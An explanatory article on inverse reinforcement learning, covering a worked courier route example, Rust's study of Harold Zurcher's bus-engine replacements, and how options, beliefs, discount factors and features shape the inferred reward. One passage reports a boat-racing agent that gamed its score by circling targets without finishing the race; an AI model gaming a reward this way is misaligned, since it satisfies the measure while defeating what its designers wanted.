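# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from expert demonstrations, and the human knowledge it depends on

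## What inverse reinforcement learning is and when to use it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from records of a person or system acting. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action, for how good it is for whoever is acting, and IRL looks for one that would make the recorded actions sensible. The person or system in the records is called the demonstrator, or the expert where skill matters, and each recorded sequence of states and actions is a demonstration. The method is called inverse because in ordinary reinforcement learning a program receives rewards and learns, by trial and error, behaviour that collects as much reward as it can.

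*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early application in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded data, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Economists run a very similar calculation to forecast how people will respond to a new tax or toll.

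Records of demonstrations alone are never enough to infer a reward. Someone also has to specify what else the demonstrator could have done, what might have mattered to them, and how reliably they chose what they wanted. A mistake in any of these carries over into the inferred reward.

### From reward to behaviour, and back

Most work on IRL models the demonstrator's decisions as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states s are the situations the demonstrator can be in, and the actions a are the things they can do there. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened before. The last two parts are the reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward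 of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the total discounted reward that someone who follows the policy can expect from a given state onwards:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting at s₀ = s

The Q-function answers a slightly different question: how good is it to take action a now and follow the policy afterwards?

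Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

A slow lane that leads to an empty motorway has a low immediate reward but a high Q-value. People who plan ahead choose by something like Q, so an analyst (the person who sets up and runs the inference) cannot infer rewards directly from individual actions.

The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest value, given the reward. In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The inverse problem, as Arora and Doshi define it, is to find the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given the rest of the decision process. In the classical version, the analyst must already have the full list of states and actions, and the transition probabilities. "Best explains" also needs a definition, because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

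### A courier and three routes

A courier drives parcels from a depot to a hospital and can take any of three routes. The log covers 20 trips.

| Route | Minutes | School streets passed | Trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| C | 18 | 0 | 2 |

The fastest route is not the favourite, so something other than time seems to matter. Suppose the reward of a route depends on its minutes and its school streets, with a fixed penalty for each:

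r = −w₁ × minutes − w₂ × school streets

The courier makes one choice and the trip ends, so there are no later rewards to add and Q is the same as r.

The next ingredient is a behavioural model, an assumed link between the courier's reward and the courier's choices. The commonest is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(route) = exp(β r(route)) / Σ exp(β r(other)), summed over all three routes

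Here β is the rationality coefficient. The courier picks routes at random when β = 0 and takes the best route on nearly every trip when β is large. The analyst can infer only the product of β and the penalties from the trips, so the analyst fixes β at 1 and measures the penalties on that scale.

Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves a difference in value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start the inversion for long sequential problems with the same step, using Q-values in place of r.

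Routes B and C differ only in time, so they come first:

ln(12/2) = 1.792 = 4w₁, which gives w₁ = 0.448 per minute

Route B takes four minutes longer than A and avoids two school streets:

ln(12/6) = 0.693 = 2w₂ − 4w₁, which gives w₂ = 1.242 per school street

Dividing 1.242 by 0.448 gives about 2.8, so the courier will drive about that many extra minutes to avoid one school street. This figure does not depend on β.

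With only twenty trips, the penalty per minute is much more sensitive to small changes in the counts than the exchange rate between minutes and school streets. Moving one trip from B to C lowers the penalty to 0.325, while moving one from C to B raises it to 0.641, nearly double the lower value. The exchange rate goes only from 2.9 to 2.6. The calculation had two equations and two unknowns, so it would have fitted almost any counts perfectly, and the perfect fit is no evidence that the softmax rule or the choice of features was right.

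### What people supplied before the sum could start

The analyst and a domain specialist between them supplied what the log of trips did not contain: the options, the features, the choice rule and any assurance that the trips meant what they seemed to mean. A domain specialist is someone who knows the field, and need not be the demonstrator. Here the specialist might be a dispatcher who knows the town.

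The inferred penalty depends on which routes were available. Suppose a bridge on route C was open on only five of the twenty days, and that on those days the courier took A once, B twice and C twice. The totals are still 6, 12 and 2, but the courier chose B and C equally often when both were available, so the penalty per minute comes out as zero. The table doesn't show when the bridge was open, but the dispatcher would know.

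The choice of features matters about as much. An analyst who left out school streets and fitted the minutes alone by maximum likelihood would get a penalty of 0.076 per minute, about a sixth of the earlier figure. The fitted model would then predict A as the most common choice, on 44 per cent of trips, when the courier took it on 30 per cent. Even with the feature included, the analyst cannot tell from the log whether children, speed humps or cameras put the courier off, since school streets have all three.

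If an analyst assumed that the courier always takes the best route, all three routes would have to be equally good, because the courier used all three. They are equally good only if both penalties are zero. The softmax choice rule avoids this conclusion by allowing for choices that look second-best.

The estimated penalty per minute depends heavily on the two trips on C. If a trainee drove them, or the tracker placed the van on the wrong road, the true count for C is zero. The logarithm of 12/0 has no finite value, so the data would put no upper limit on the penalty.

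Real travel data raise the same questions, with more possible answers. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) considers a traveller who detours around a toll road. The detour could come from sensitivity to price, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, poor information, a gap in the GPS record or congestion caused by other drivers. A sufficiently flexible reward model can fit all six and represent their effects as preferences.

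### Why anyone infers a reward

The most obvious reason to infer a reward function is that people are bad at writing one down. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A designer might award +1 for each action that reduces the difference in speed with the traffic and −1 for each that increases it. This leaves out the gaps in front and behind, so the designer adds terms and tunes them against each other, sometimes for a long time. A reward that looks adequate can also produce unintended behaviour once a learner optimises it. In the boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on the game's score circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets. It beat human players' scores by 20 per cent on average without needing to finish the race.

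In some fields, nobody has a formula for the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the example of particle accelerators, where operators judge whether a beam is "good" using intuitions they have built up over decades. They can produce a good beam more easily than they can define one, and IRL is meant for roughly this situation.

The other main reason is that a reward can carry over to situations where copied actions fail. Suppose roadworks add six minutes to the courier's route B. A program that had copied the courier's habits would have no way to forecast the courier's response, and would still send 60 per cent of trips by B. The penalties give B a new value of −8.96, against −6.96 for A and −8.06 for C. Under the softmax rule, 68 per cent of trips would then go by A, 23 per cent by C and 9 per cent by B. This forecast could be wrong, for instance if the courier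 minds each extra minute more as the trip gets longer.

Rawat and Rust describe a more dramatic example from 2018, when Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. A policy from an imitation method failed completely, but the agent could develop a new crawling gait using a reward that their IRL method had recovered. The proof behind the method is narrower than this result suggests, since it covers only deterministic dynamics and rewards that depend on the state alone.

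Economists want transfer for a different purpose, which is to predict the effects of policies that have not been tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so there is little historical evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust summarise, inferred consumers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated what would happen under others. They found that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the assumption that the inferred preferences would stay the same after the reform.

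That assumption needs checking each time. Tran and colleagues point out that a learned reward transfers only if it has captured a stable preference rather than one city's opportunities, congestion or sensor quirks. Their review of transport studies found little evidence on either responses to real interventions or transfer between road networks, so the best argument for IRL has the least direct support, at least in that field.

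The exact reward matters less when the dynamics and the discount factor will stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, in that case and under its softmax-type model, every reward that solves the fitting problem gives the same difference in value between two policies. An analyst needs to identify one particular reward only when the dynamics or the discount factor will differ, or when someone wants to interpret the reward numbers themselves.

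### Copying, comparing and writing by hand

The obvious alternative to IRL is behavioural cloning, which treats each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output, and fits a policy by supervised learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that this requires no knowledge of the dynamics or the reward. With IRL, even after the reward has been inferred, a learner must usually still interact with the environment, or a model of it, to turn the reward into a policy. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) argues that cloning is often enough, and needs less computation and data, if the aim is to reproduce what the expert does under the same dynamics and incentives.

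Its errors compound over long sequences. A small error takes the copy into a state slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes a larger error, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes the resulting divergence as growing roughly with the square of the number of steps. A known remedy is to let the copy act, ask the expert what they would have done in the states it reached, and retrain it on the answers. This works well when an expert is available, but Tran and colleagues observe that collections of past journeys rarely allow such questions.

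Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a robot car that must cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a certain junction, but it hasn't learned what to do at a junction the expert never visited. An IRL system might learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere. This works only if somebody thought to record speed limits and stop signs. Gammelli and colleagues add that if the robot's body or abilities differ from the expert's, the expert's best policy may not be best for the robot, and faithful copying is then the wrong goal.

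A less familiar argument against cloning applies when the demonstrator has many equally good options and chooses among them in a complicated way. Cloning requires learning how the demonstrator chooses, which is unnecessary if the goal is only to get equally good results. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that in some such settings a learner can match the demonstrator's reward even though cloning is impossible. The learner needs a suitably small class of possible rewards to search, and a person has to supply that class.

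In a third approach, an assessor compares two trajectories and picks the better one, and the analyst fits a reward to the answers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats comparisons and demonstrations as the same kind of evidence because both are choices. The assessor chooses between two trajectories, while the demonstrator chooses from every trajectory they could have produced.

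*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow the set of possible rewards further than demonstrations can. A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while an assessor can rank any two trajectories, including ones nobody would choose. For example, the courier's log has no information about routes with five school streets, but a dispatcher could ask about them. However, the result concerns what comparisons could rule out in total. A single comparison gives only one inequality, whereas a good demonstration gives one for every alternative the expert passed over.

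Comparisons therefore suit tasks that people can judge but cannot perform, while demonstrations suit tasks in which skilled people already leave records as they work. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) built a method that learns from both and found that combining types of feedback was often better than relying on one.

Writing the reward by hand is still often the right choice. If success is easy to state and measure, as in chess, inferring the reward from experts only adds noise. Gammelli and colleagues also advise against any kind of imitation when the expert is inconsistent or well short of optimal, and suggest that reinforcement learning may do better where trial runs are easy to run, for instance in a good simulator. Someone still has to write the reward, and check that the agent doesn't earn it in unintended ways.

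IRL is the strongest candidate when all of these conditions hold. Competent people already do the task, and records of their work are available. They cannot state their trade-offs exactly, but they or their colleagues can list the factors that might matter. Someone also wants to use the answer in circumstances the records do not cover, or wants to know the trade-off for its own sake, as a town planner might with the figure of 2.8 minutes.

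### Where the idea came from

Researchers in three fields arrived at the problem separately. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which quadratic cost functions, if any, a given linear control law minimises. Engineers still call this problem inverse optimal control.

In economics, Daniel McFadden had worked out by 1973 how to infer preferences from single choices, such as one among several products. In 1987, John Rust extended the method to choices that unfold over time, with a study of when a bus company replaced its engines. His derivation offers a reason why the courier's choices might follow the softmax rule. The demonstrator always takes the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. If the unseen parts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, independently for each option, then the observer sees softmax probabilities. On this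 reading, the courier may have had a reason for each of the two trips by route C that the log does not record, so they need not have been mistakes.

Machine learning was the last field to take up this problem. Russell (1998) posed it in the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, partly as a way to model human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first methods under the name inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They intended the methods both for teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and for discovering what a natural system is optimising.

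Rawat and Rust show that economists and computer scientists have since converged on much the same equations. Economists mostly want to predict what people will do after a change in policy, while computer scientists mostly want to train an agent and can accept an odd-looking reward if the agent behaves well.

In either field, an analyst follows roughly the same steps. The analyst first describes the decision the demonstrator faced, including the options and the dynamics, then chooses the features on which the reward may depend, gathers and screens demonstrations, and selects a behavioural model to connect reward with action. A computer can fit the reward only after these steps. The analyst then checks which other rewards would have fitted equally well and tests the chosen one on situations not used in the fitting. After a failure at this stage, the analyst usually returns to an earlier step,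 and often to the people who know the work.

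## Describing the decision the demonstrator faced

To describe the decision, an analyst fixes every part of the Markov decision process except the reward: the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor γ. Rearranging the definition of Q shows why errors here matter:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

The demonstrator's choices carry information about Q, the expected long-run value of taking a given action in a given state. To infer the reward r, the analyst subtracts from Q the expected future value, computed from the assumed dynamics and discount factor. If either assumption is wrong, the error ends up in r. A wrong list of states or actions introduces error before this subtraction, by distorting the estimate of Q drawn from the choices.

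### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, and had worked in bus maintenance there for over 20 years. Each month, he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with one rebuilt in the company's shop. Replacement cost thousands of dollars, but an old engine needed more upkeep and might fail with passengers on board. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) tried to infer from Zurcher's decisions how he weighed these costs, including the customer goodwill lost after a breakdown, for which Rust had no figures.

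Zurcher supplied maintenance records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust fitted the model to 104 of the newer buses, which gave 8,156 monthly observations.

The state was the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. The actions were "keep" and "replace". Rust estimated the dynamics from odometer readings. In a typical month, a bus bought in 1975 stayed in the same interval with probability 0.39, moved up one with probability 0.60 and moved up two with probability 0.01. Replacement reset the mileage to zero, which assumes that a rebuilt engine is as good as a new one. Zurcher said it was at least as good. Rust set γ at 0.9999 a month, so a cost a year away counted almost as much as one today.

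If x is the number of the mileage interval, starting from zero, the simplest version of the reward was:

r(x, keep) = −w₁x

r(x, replace) = −w₂

For the 1975 buses, the best-fitting weights were w₁ = 0.00229 and w₂ = 10.075. These weights have no natural unit, but Zurcher's cost figures allow them to be converted to dollars. Replacing one of these engines cost $7,513 on average, so one point of reward was worth $7,513/10.075, or about $746. Monthly upkeep therefore rose by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. The last row of the table applies the same conversion to the weights Rust obtained with γ set to zero.

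| | Newer buses (1979–83) | 1975 buses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of replacing an engine | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly upkeep per 5,000 miles, γ = 0.9999 | $3.75 | $1.70 |
| Rise in monthly upkeep per 5,000 miles, γ = 0 | about $126 | about $70 |

Engines in the newer buses cost about a quarter more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. The middle row explained this, since he would have had good reason to replace them earlier if their upkeep costs rose more than twice as fast as those of the older buses' engines.

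Rust also needed Zurcher's help with the shape of the upkeep cost. Rust tried a straight line, a square root, a quadratic, a cubic and others, and could not reject any of them with a statistical test. Their predictions differed beyond 300,000 miles, a mileage few buses had reached. Under the cubic, the monthly chance of replacement rose sharply after that point, while under the quadratic it fell after 350,000 miles. Rust asked Zurcher which replacement curve best represented his own behaviour. Zurcher picked the curves from the straight line and the square root, which level off at 7 or 8 per cent, and explained that upkeep rises very slowly with mileage. People can be wrong about their own habits, but the records held almost no evidence on this question.

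### Information that nobody recorded

Analysts usually build the state from whatever the records contain and keep it small enough for a computer to solve the problem. In Rust's case, using 175 mileage intervals instead of 90 left the conclusions basically unchanged, so coarseness did little harm, but missing information was a more serious problem.

If Zurcher had looked only at mileage, his best policy would have been to replace every engine soon after it crossed a fixed threshold. He actually replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust concluded that Zurcher probably knew things the odometer did not show. A component might have failed, a driver might have reported that the bus was running well, or all the service bays might have been full. Rust added a random term to the reward of each action to represent such unobserved state variables, which leads to the softmax rule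 as described earlier.

That step assumes that, once the mileage is known, the unrecorded factors in one month are unrelated to those in the next. A bus with a persistent fault would violate this assumption. Rust's test found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses but found strong evidence against it for the newer ones, so the $1.70 figure is better supported than the $3.75 figure.

Information missing from a dataset can also make competent people look careless. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give the example of two treatments, A for patients with low blood pressure and B for those with high. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that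 doctors choose badly 25 per cent of the time. The records are also consistent with doctors who always choose correctly, so the analyst has to decide whether to trust the records or the doctors, and Benac and colleagues trust the doctors.

They then estimate how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' choices to be close to optimal. Their method first fits one reward, r̄, to all the trajectories, using only the recorded state x. It then freezes r̄ and gives each trajectory n its own adjustments:

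rₙ(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ κₖ(x) zₙₖₐ, summed over a set of reference points k

The factor κₖ(x) is close to 1 when x is near reference point k and close to 0 when x is far from it, so each adjustment z changes the reward of one action in one region. A penalty keeps the adjustments small and few. Their average total size per trajectory measures how much information might be missing, and their positions show where it might be missing.

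Benac and colleagues tested the measure in simulations where they knew what was hidden. In a navigation task, the agent turned left or right at a fork according to a hidden signal. Ordinary IRL matched 67.9 per cent of the actions near the fork, and the adjusted version matched 99.6 per cent with adjustments of size 1.2. Adding a second fork governed by the same signal left the size almost unchanged, at 1.1, but giving the second fork its own signal raised it to 2.7. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the size rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state.

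They also used MIMIC-IV, a database of real intensive-care stays, to study treatment of low blood pressure. The state had 14 clinical variables plus time, and clinicians could give fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. With every variable included, ordinary IRL matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' actions. The adjusted version matched 89 per cent, with adjustments of size 5.6. When the state included only time, the adjustments had size 13.7, and adding variables that predict treatment poorly barely reduced them.

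The method fits each stay's adjustments to the decisions made during that same stay, so the 89 per cent does not measure how well it forecasts decisions. The method also cannot distinguish a clinician who saw something unrecorded from one who made a mistake, since both require an adjustment. The adjustments are probably most useful as a list of moments to ask clinicians about.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

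Zurcher had options that Rust's model left out. He could move an ageing bus to charter work or a quiet route, or keep it as a spare, and lighter use is a substitute for more maintenance. Rust acknowledged that a choice between keeping and replacing was "not strictly correct", and reduced the problem by excluding the older buses. Limiting the model to two actions meant that Rust could solve it and had data on both.

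The opposite error is to assume the demonstrator had options they lacked, as with the courier's closed bridge. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

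Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids, where the reward depended on crossing lava, reaching a goal and the time taken. A simulated person chose the best path from a list. A program then inferred the reward twice, once with the person's real list and once with a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the program lost by acting on the second inference instead of the first. The researchers ran 24 cases for each type of error.

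| Assumed list compared with the real one | Did the person have the best path? | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some paths missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some paths missing, others added | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the program did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst path on the assumed list, because the program then infers something close to the opposite of the true reward.

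Suppose a courier's van is too tall for the town's low bridges and can use only two routes, one that takes 18 minutes and passes two school streets and another that takes 25 minutes and passes three. The courier sensibly takes the first. An analyst who doesn't know about the second route, and who thinks the courier turned down a 10-minute route with no schools, will conclude that the courier prefers longer routes that pass schools.

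Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. But the peanut example shows that a long list has its own drawback, and the researchers drew most of their lists at random, which they admit is unrealistic. It is better to ask someone who knows what the options were, such as a dispatcher who knows the height of the van or a mechanic who knows whether a rebuilt engine was in stock.

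### Beliefs about consequences

People choose according to what they expect to happen, but records of what did happen don't include those expectations. Most analysts therefore assume rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs about the probabilities of outcomes are correct. The analyst can then estimate the dynamics from the records and treat the result as the demonstrator's beliefs, as Rust did with the odometer readings.

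The assumption is most plausible for someone who has made the same decision many times, sees the results and has reason to care about them. Rust argued that Zurcher had had plenty of time to learn and, if he valued his job, good reason to choose well. The assumption is harder to defend for a trainee, or for outcomes so rare that even an expert has seen only a few. When it fails, the method infers a preference the person doesn't have. For example, someone who overestimates the danger of an action will seem to dislike the action itself. A later section gives an example involving the courier.

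Even people with long experience can hold wrong beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025). Instead of inferring the reward, the study took it as known (1 for winning the game, 0 for losing it) and inferred what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affected their chances. Anderson and colleagues argue that distorted beliefs explain the professionals' suboptimal play. An analyst who assumed the servers' beliefs were correct would have had to explain the same serves by something like a preference for one side of the court.

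Some algorithms never estimate the dynamics and work directly from recorded transitions between states. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations. The algorithms treat the average of the outcomes that actually followed as what the demonstrator expected.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, under the standard behavioural models, an analyst who assumes the wrong dynamics or discount factor has no general guarantee of inferring a reward with the right optimal policies. The paper supposes that small errors would do little harm, but Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. Both results concern what can be guaranteed for every reward under consideration, so a particular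 application may do much better.

### Assuming or estimating the discount factor

Most analysts choose a plausible discount factor γ and keep it fixed, because they cannot infer it from choices alone without restricting the reward in some way. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give 0.95 as a typical value. A company's finance office may know a suitable interest rate, but there is no comparable source for individuals, and Abbring and Daljord note that estimates vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice.

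A manager with a discount factor of γ = 0 would spend $7,513 on an engine only if it saved a comparable amount that same month. For γ = 0 to explain Zurcher's replacements, monthly upkeep on the 1975 buses would have to rise by about $70 per 5,000 miles, so that a bus with 300,000 miles cost some $4,200 a month more to run than one with a new engine. Rust considered increases on this scale implausible. Changing γ within a sensible range, to 0.98 or 0.999999, made a negligible difference to the estimated costs.

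The statistical case against γ = 0 is weaker than this argument from plausibility. Rust wrote that the data "clearly reject" γ = 0, but his p-value for the 1975 buses was 0.053. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the dataset from the raw files, found some months coded differently, and got 0.078. The summary of the paper's replication data, which covers all six of Rust's tests, describes the p-values as essentially the same as the originals.

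These tests also depend on the assumed shape of the upkeep cost. With a linear cost, the log-likelihood for all the buses (a measure of fit; higher is better) was −300.3 for γ = 0.9999 and −306.6 for γ = 0. With a cubic cost, the values were −296.5 and −296.4. When Rust allowed any shape, both were −261.6. A model with a flexible enough reward can therefore fit just as well with a completely wrong discount factor, and the mistake appears only when someone uses the model to forecast. Rust's two versions gave matching predictions of how many engines Zurcher would buy at the actual price, but the version with γ = 0 predicted a much stronger response to a change in price.

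To estimate γ, an analyst needs something that changes the demonstrator's future without changing the present. Suppose the bus company had learned in January that engines would cost more from June. Costs in January are the same either way, so any rush to replace engines that month reflects how much the manager cares about June:

change in ln[P(replace)/P(keep)] = γ × change in the expected future advantage of replacing

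If the analyst knew the last term, the future advantage, one division would give γ. But that term depends on γ, so the equation can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord prove that there are finitely many, leaving aside values of γ close to 1, and only one in some types of problem, such as renewal problems, in which an action resets the state, as replacing an engine does. Rust had no variable that affected only later costs, because higher mileage also raises this month's upkeep.

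Economists have used expected improvements in future video games to study console purchases, and regulations that change only later expenses to study the adoption of green technology. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that such studies also impose other restrictions, such as a particular formula for the payoffs, which can narrow the answer to a single value. Modeling people who give extra weight to the present requires two discount parameters, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the analyst then needs at least two restrictions of this kind.

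The analyst must also be sure that the variable does not affect present rewards. If the January announcement had caused a queue at the engine shop, replacing an engine that month would also have become harder, and the estimate of γ would be wrong. The person running the garage would remember the queue, which would not appear in the log of replacements.

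## Choosing what the reward may depend on

A feature is a measured property of a state or action that the analyst allows the reward to depend on. Rust's model of bus upkeep has one feature, mileage. The courier's reward has two, minutes and school streets. A fitting method can set weights only for the features it is given, so whoever chooses the features limits in advance what the method can infer the demonstrator cared about. Domain knowledge enters mainly through this choice.

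*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) points out that a finite set of features restricts which rewards can be learned, even when a neural network combines the features instead of a less flexible weighted sum.

### A table, a weighted sum or a network

An analyst can use a tabular reward, which gives each state its own number instead of computing it from features. It can represent any preference over the listed states. For the courier, setting route B to 0 puts A at ln(6/12) = −0.69 and C at ln(2/12) = −1.79. These values exactly match the route frequencies in the log, but they give no value for a fourth route. A tabular reward needs evidence about every state, and in a problem of realistic size the demonstrator never visits most of them.

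The usual alternative is a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

A weighted sum of features has only one weight per feature to estimate, so a small set of demonstrations can be enough, and the weights apply in any state where someone can measure the features. But the true reward may not be a weighted sum. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) built a test map of red and blue cells where it isn't. Each cell's features were the colours of the nine cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward was positive if exactly four were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. In a weighted sum, turning a particular cell blue always changes the reward by the same amount, so no weights can make a fourth blue cell good and a fifth one bad.

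A neural network passes the features through layers of adjustable weights and can represent combinations like this. Given 128 demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random, the network reconstructed the reward accurately. But a person who knew the rule could also have made the linear model work by adding "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue" as features.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) take a middle course in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They score a language model's answers on eight properties that practitioners chose, such as length and helpfulness. They also include the squares and pairwise products of these properties, and fit one weight to each of the resulting 44 terms. The reward can then be nonlinear in the properties, and a reader can still see what each term contributes.

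Networks need more demonstrations than weighted sums do because many different networks can fit the same few demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop and a person, in a scene represented by 19 numbers for positions and rotations. From one demonstration, the robot could infer that the user wants the mug away from the laptop, close to the person, or moving in a curve. With little data, a network may learn whichever coincidental pattern fits best, and the robot may then behave strangely when the laptop moves.

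### The courier without school streets

An analyst who leaves out school streets gets a penalty of 0.076 per minute instead of the full model's 0.448. With the smaller penalty, the model's average trip takes 13.2 minutes, which matches the average in the log. The fastest route is also the only one that passes schools, so the courier's avoidance of schools looks like a lack of interest in speed.

Now suppose the town opens a road that takes 9 minutes and passes three school streets. The two models compare it with route B as follows, where a positive number favours the new road:

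Minutes only: 0.076 × 5 = 0.38, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the new road

Full model: 0.448 × 5 − 1.242 × 3 = −1.49, or odds of about 4.4 to 1 for B

With all four routes open, 32 per cent of trips take the new road under the reduced model and 12 per cent under the full model.

An analyst could easily miss the error. The reduced model matches the average trip time exactly because it was fitted to do so. It predicts 0.88 school streets per trip when the courier averaged 0.60, but only someone who had counted school streets could make that comparison. The model also poorly matches the share of trips on each route, which suggests that something is missing but doesn't show what it is.

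A network that used only minutes would remove even this clue. Each of the three routes takes a different time, so a flexible curve can pass through all three values and fit the log exactly. A parabola through them implies that the courier likes trips of about 13 minutes best. It gives odds of 3.5 to 1 for B over the new road, which happens to be nearly right. But it would give the same odds for B over a 9-minute road with no schools, while the full model gives odds of more than 9 to 1 for that road over B.

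Superfluous features are often less harmful than missing ones. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes a simulated test that added two or five terms with no effect on the true reward. The method still beat its baseline in both cases. However, the data must vary enough to determine each extra feature's weight. The courier's three routes provide only two independent comparisons, so a third penalty would have no unique value. An analyst with a long list of features needs either more varied records or a specialist who can shorten the list. Engineers who model a whole road network face the same choice for thousands of streets.

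### Starting from a handwritten rule

Specialists often have a rough rule for what is good or bad, and an analyst can train a network on that rule before training it on demonstrations. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, tried this with 25,000 driving samples from 13 drivers in the centre of Milton Keynes, England. A laser scanner produced a grid map of the vehicle's surroundings, and the network assigned each cell a cost, which is a negative reward.

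Demonstrations train such a network unevenly, because the corrections come almost entirely from cells that the drivers or the planning program visited. A handwritten rule can give a cost for every cell, so the researchers first trained the network to reproduce a rule's map, then refined it on the driving data. The rule marked a cell as an obstacle if the laser points in it spanned too large a range of heights, and widened each obstacle to allow for the vehicle's size.

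| Source of the costs | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from drivers' paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten rule | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Driving data only | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Handwritten rule, then driving data | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Lower is better in both columns. The first measures how improbable the drivers' actual paths were under the model, and the second measures how far paths sampled from the model were from the actual ones. Most of the improvement in the first column came from the driving data. Starting from the rule improved that column only a little, but it cut the distance in the second by a further 17 per cent. It also made the network less likely to accept a path that would end in a collision.

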